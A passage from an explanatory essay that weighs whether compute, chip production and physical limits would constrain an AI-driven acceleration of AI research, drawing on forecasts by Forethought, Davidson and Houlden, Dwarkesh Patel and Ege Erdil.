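AI researchers use some of that compute themselves. According to Dwarkesh Patel, coding-agent use among the heaviest tenth of users at OpenAI's research staff rose from about $1,000 a day at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values this use at the prices outside customers pay, which probably exceed OpenAI's costs.

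At that rate, agents would soon compete with experiments for compute. Suppose agents use 1% of a company's research compute today, which is only a guess. If their use doubles every month while the company's compute grows fourfold a year, agents will need all of it in about eight months. Models that need less compute would delay this, but the company would still have to divide its chips between agents and their experiments.

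Staff disagree more about how much compute matters than about whether it does. AI 2027 asked AI researchers how much progress would slow if they had a tenth of their compute, and the answer was about 40%. That implies a weight on compute of only about 0.2. Companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute, which suggests that they value it much more. The gap may arise because researchers picture a temporary cut, during which they could still use what they had learned from earlier experiments.

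OpenAI says AI research has "many potential bottlenecks", without singling out compute, and expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. People at the company still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system.

### Why mathematics is an imperfect guide

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a new result needs few experiments. Dwarkesh Patel writes that in 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. It was one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

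Patel expects AI research to go the same way, because it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. Critics of AI mathematics note that models prove theorems but seldom pose deep new questions. Patel thinks this matters less to an AI company, which mainly wants to know whether a recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter. One of Patel's examples is the transformer, which Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues researchers could have invented two years earlier, since others had already found its main ingredient. If so, researchers lacked the idea and not the compute.

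One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that models can't cheat. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Developers could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it works out general relativity.

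These measures are clear, but some require a lot of compute. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and a correct proof stays correct. Testing whether a new design improves pretraining requires training at least one model with it, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The test with pre-1700 text needs a separate pretraining run for every design.

Some AI research takes almost as few resources to check as mathematics, including the quarter of Barnett's improvements that took almost no computation to develop. Patel and Han's comparison of datasets and model designs cost between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000, a small sum for an AI company. Patel adds that the better datasets came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects. Mathematics is therefore a good guide to how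 quickly AI might produce and screen ideas for AI research, but a poor one to how quickly it could confirm them in the largest models.

### AI that designs and builds chips

Automated research could also relax the compute limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops besides the one in software. In one, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories produce better chips. In the other, AI and robots build more factories and chips, and do the mining and transport this requires.

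| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, loop alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | about 50% | about a trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Adapting factories and making the new chips, many months | about 65% | about a million-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | about 80% | about 100,000-fold |

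Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% when chip production is included. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Including chip production gives the highest odds because twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots would add to that. In the past, each doubling of research into computing hardware has doubled the computing power available per dollar about five times.

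The loops with the best odds are also the slowest. A new chip design has no effect until TSMC has made the chips, which takes months. The new chips also add to a stock of older ones, so total compute grows by less than chip performance. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and expects to add 150 next year. If AI doubled the performance of every new chip, the company would end the year with 400 units instead of 250, a gain of 60% rather than 100%.

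Increasing production would take even longer, because it needs new factories. Robots might build them faster than people do, but the robots would have to be built first. These loops could eventually remove the compute limit, but probably not during a software acceleration that lasts months.

### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, gives reasons to think there is room for growth.

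The estimate of how much software can improve starts from a person's lifetime of learning, which takes the equivalent of about 1e24 FLOP. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP, or 100,000 times as much. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might reduce the compute needed by another four to ten factors of ten, so the total room for improvement is between nine and fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve. GPT-6 Astra seems to have used only about 1e27 FLOP, which would lower the estimate by two factors of ten. The larger uncertainty is how much better than a brain software can get, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

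Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows about 3e20 erasures per joule. If one operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most 3e19 operations per joule. Current chips do about 1e13, so a three-million-fold improvement is possible in principle. But only about a 200-fold gain looks possible with current kinds of chip, and at the recent rate of improvement of 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit.

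Chip production depends on energy. AI uses between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Multiplying these two increases gives roughly the 100,000-fold figure. Capturing all the sun's output from space would allow a further billion-fold increase.

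None of these limits is close enough to slow AI in the next few years. How fast AI could approach them depends on experiments, factories and construction.

### What the forecasts assume about compute

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the most explicit forecast. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labor rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then compress at least three years of AI progress (the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) into one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress ten.

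The simulation starts with a 2-fold to 32-fold speedup in software progress, with a median of 8-fold. With equal weights on labor and compute, 900 times the labor would give a 30-fold speedup, so the median already allows heavily for limited experiments. The evidence included guesses from five researchers that such a workforce would speed up overall progress 2-fold to 20-fold.

Davidson and Houlden, however, set the elasticity of substitution at 1, so their model has no cap on speed. They give a 60% chance to three years of total progress happening in one year. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, this means six years of software progress in one year, an average of six times the old speed. The sceptics' elasticity of about 0.7 caps the speed at 5.7 times, so if the sceptics are right, this could not happen on a fixed stock of chips. With a slightly higher elasticity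 of 0.83, the cap is 32 times and it becomes possible.

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel became much more optimistic about the pace of AI progress. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

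The step from GPT-3 to GPT-6 took six years and a roughly 3,000-fold increase in training compute. No company could add that much compute in a year, so better methods would have to supply nearly all of the gain. Patel's forecast therefore requires AI researchers to find improvements as large as those that developers have previously achieved only with much larger training runs. The forecast depends on weaker assumptions about chips if part of the speed-up comes after 2027, when companies will have far more of them.

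Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects automation to take longer. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened with their view that artificial general intelligence was three decades away. By late November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 put that chance above 50%, as Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

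Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion was unlikely to improve algorithms by more than about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several factors of ten. If Ho's guess that algorithms normally improve tenfold a year is right, Erdil and Barnett's limit equals about one year of normal progress. Once algorithms reached that limit, faster progress would have to wait for more chips and the factories and data centers they require, which take years to build.
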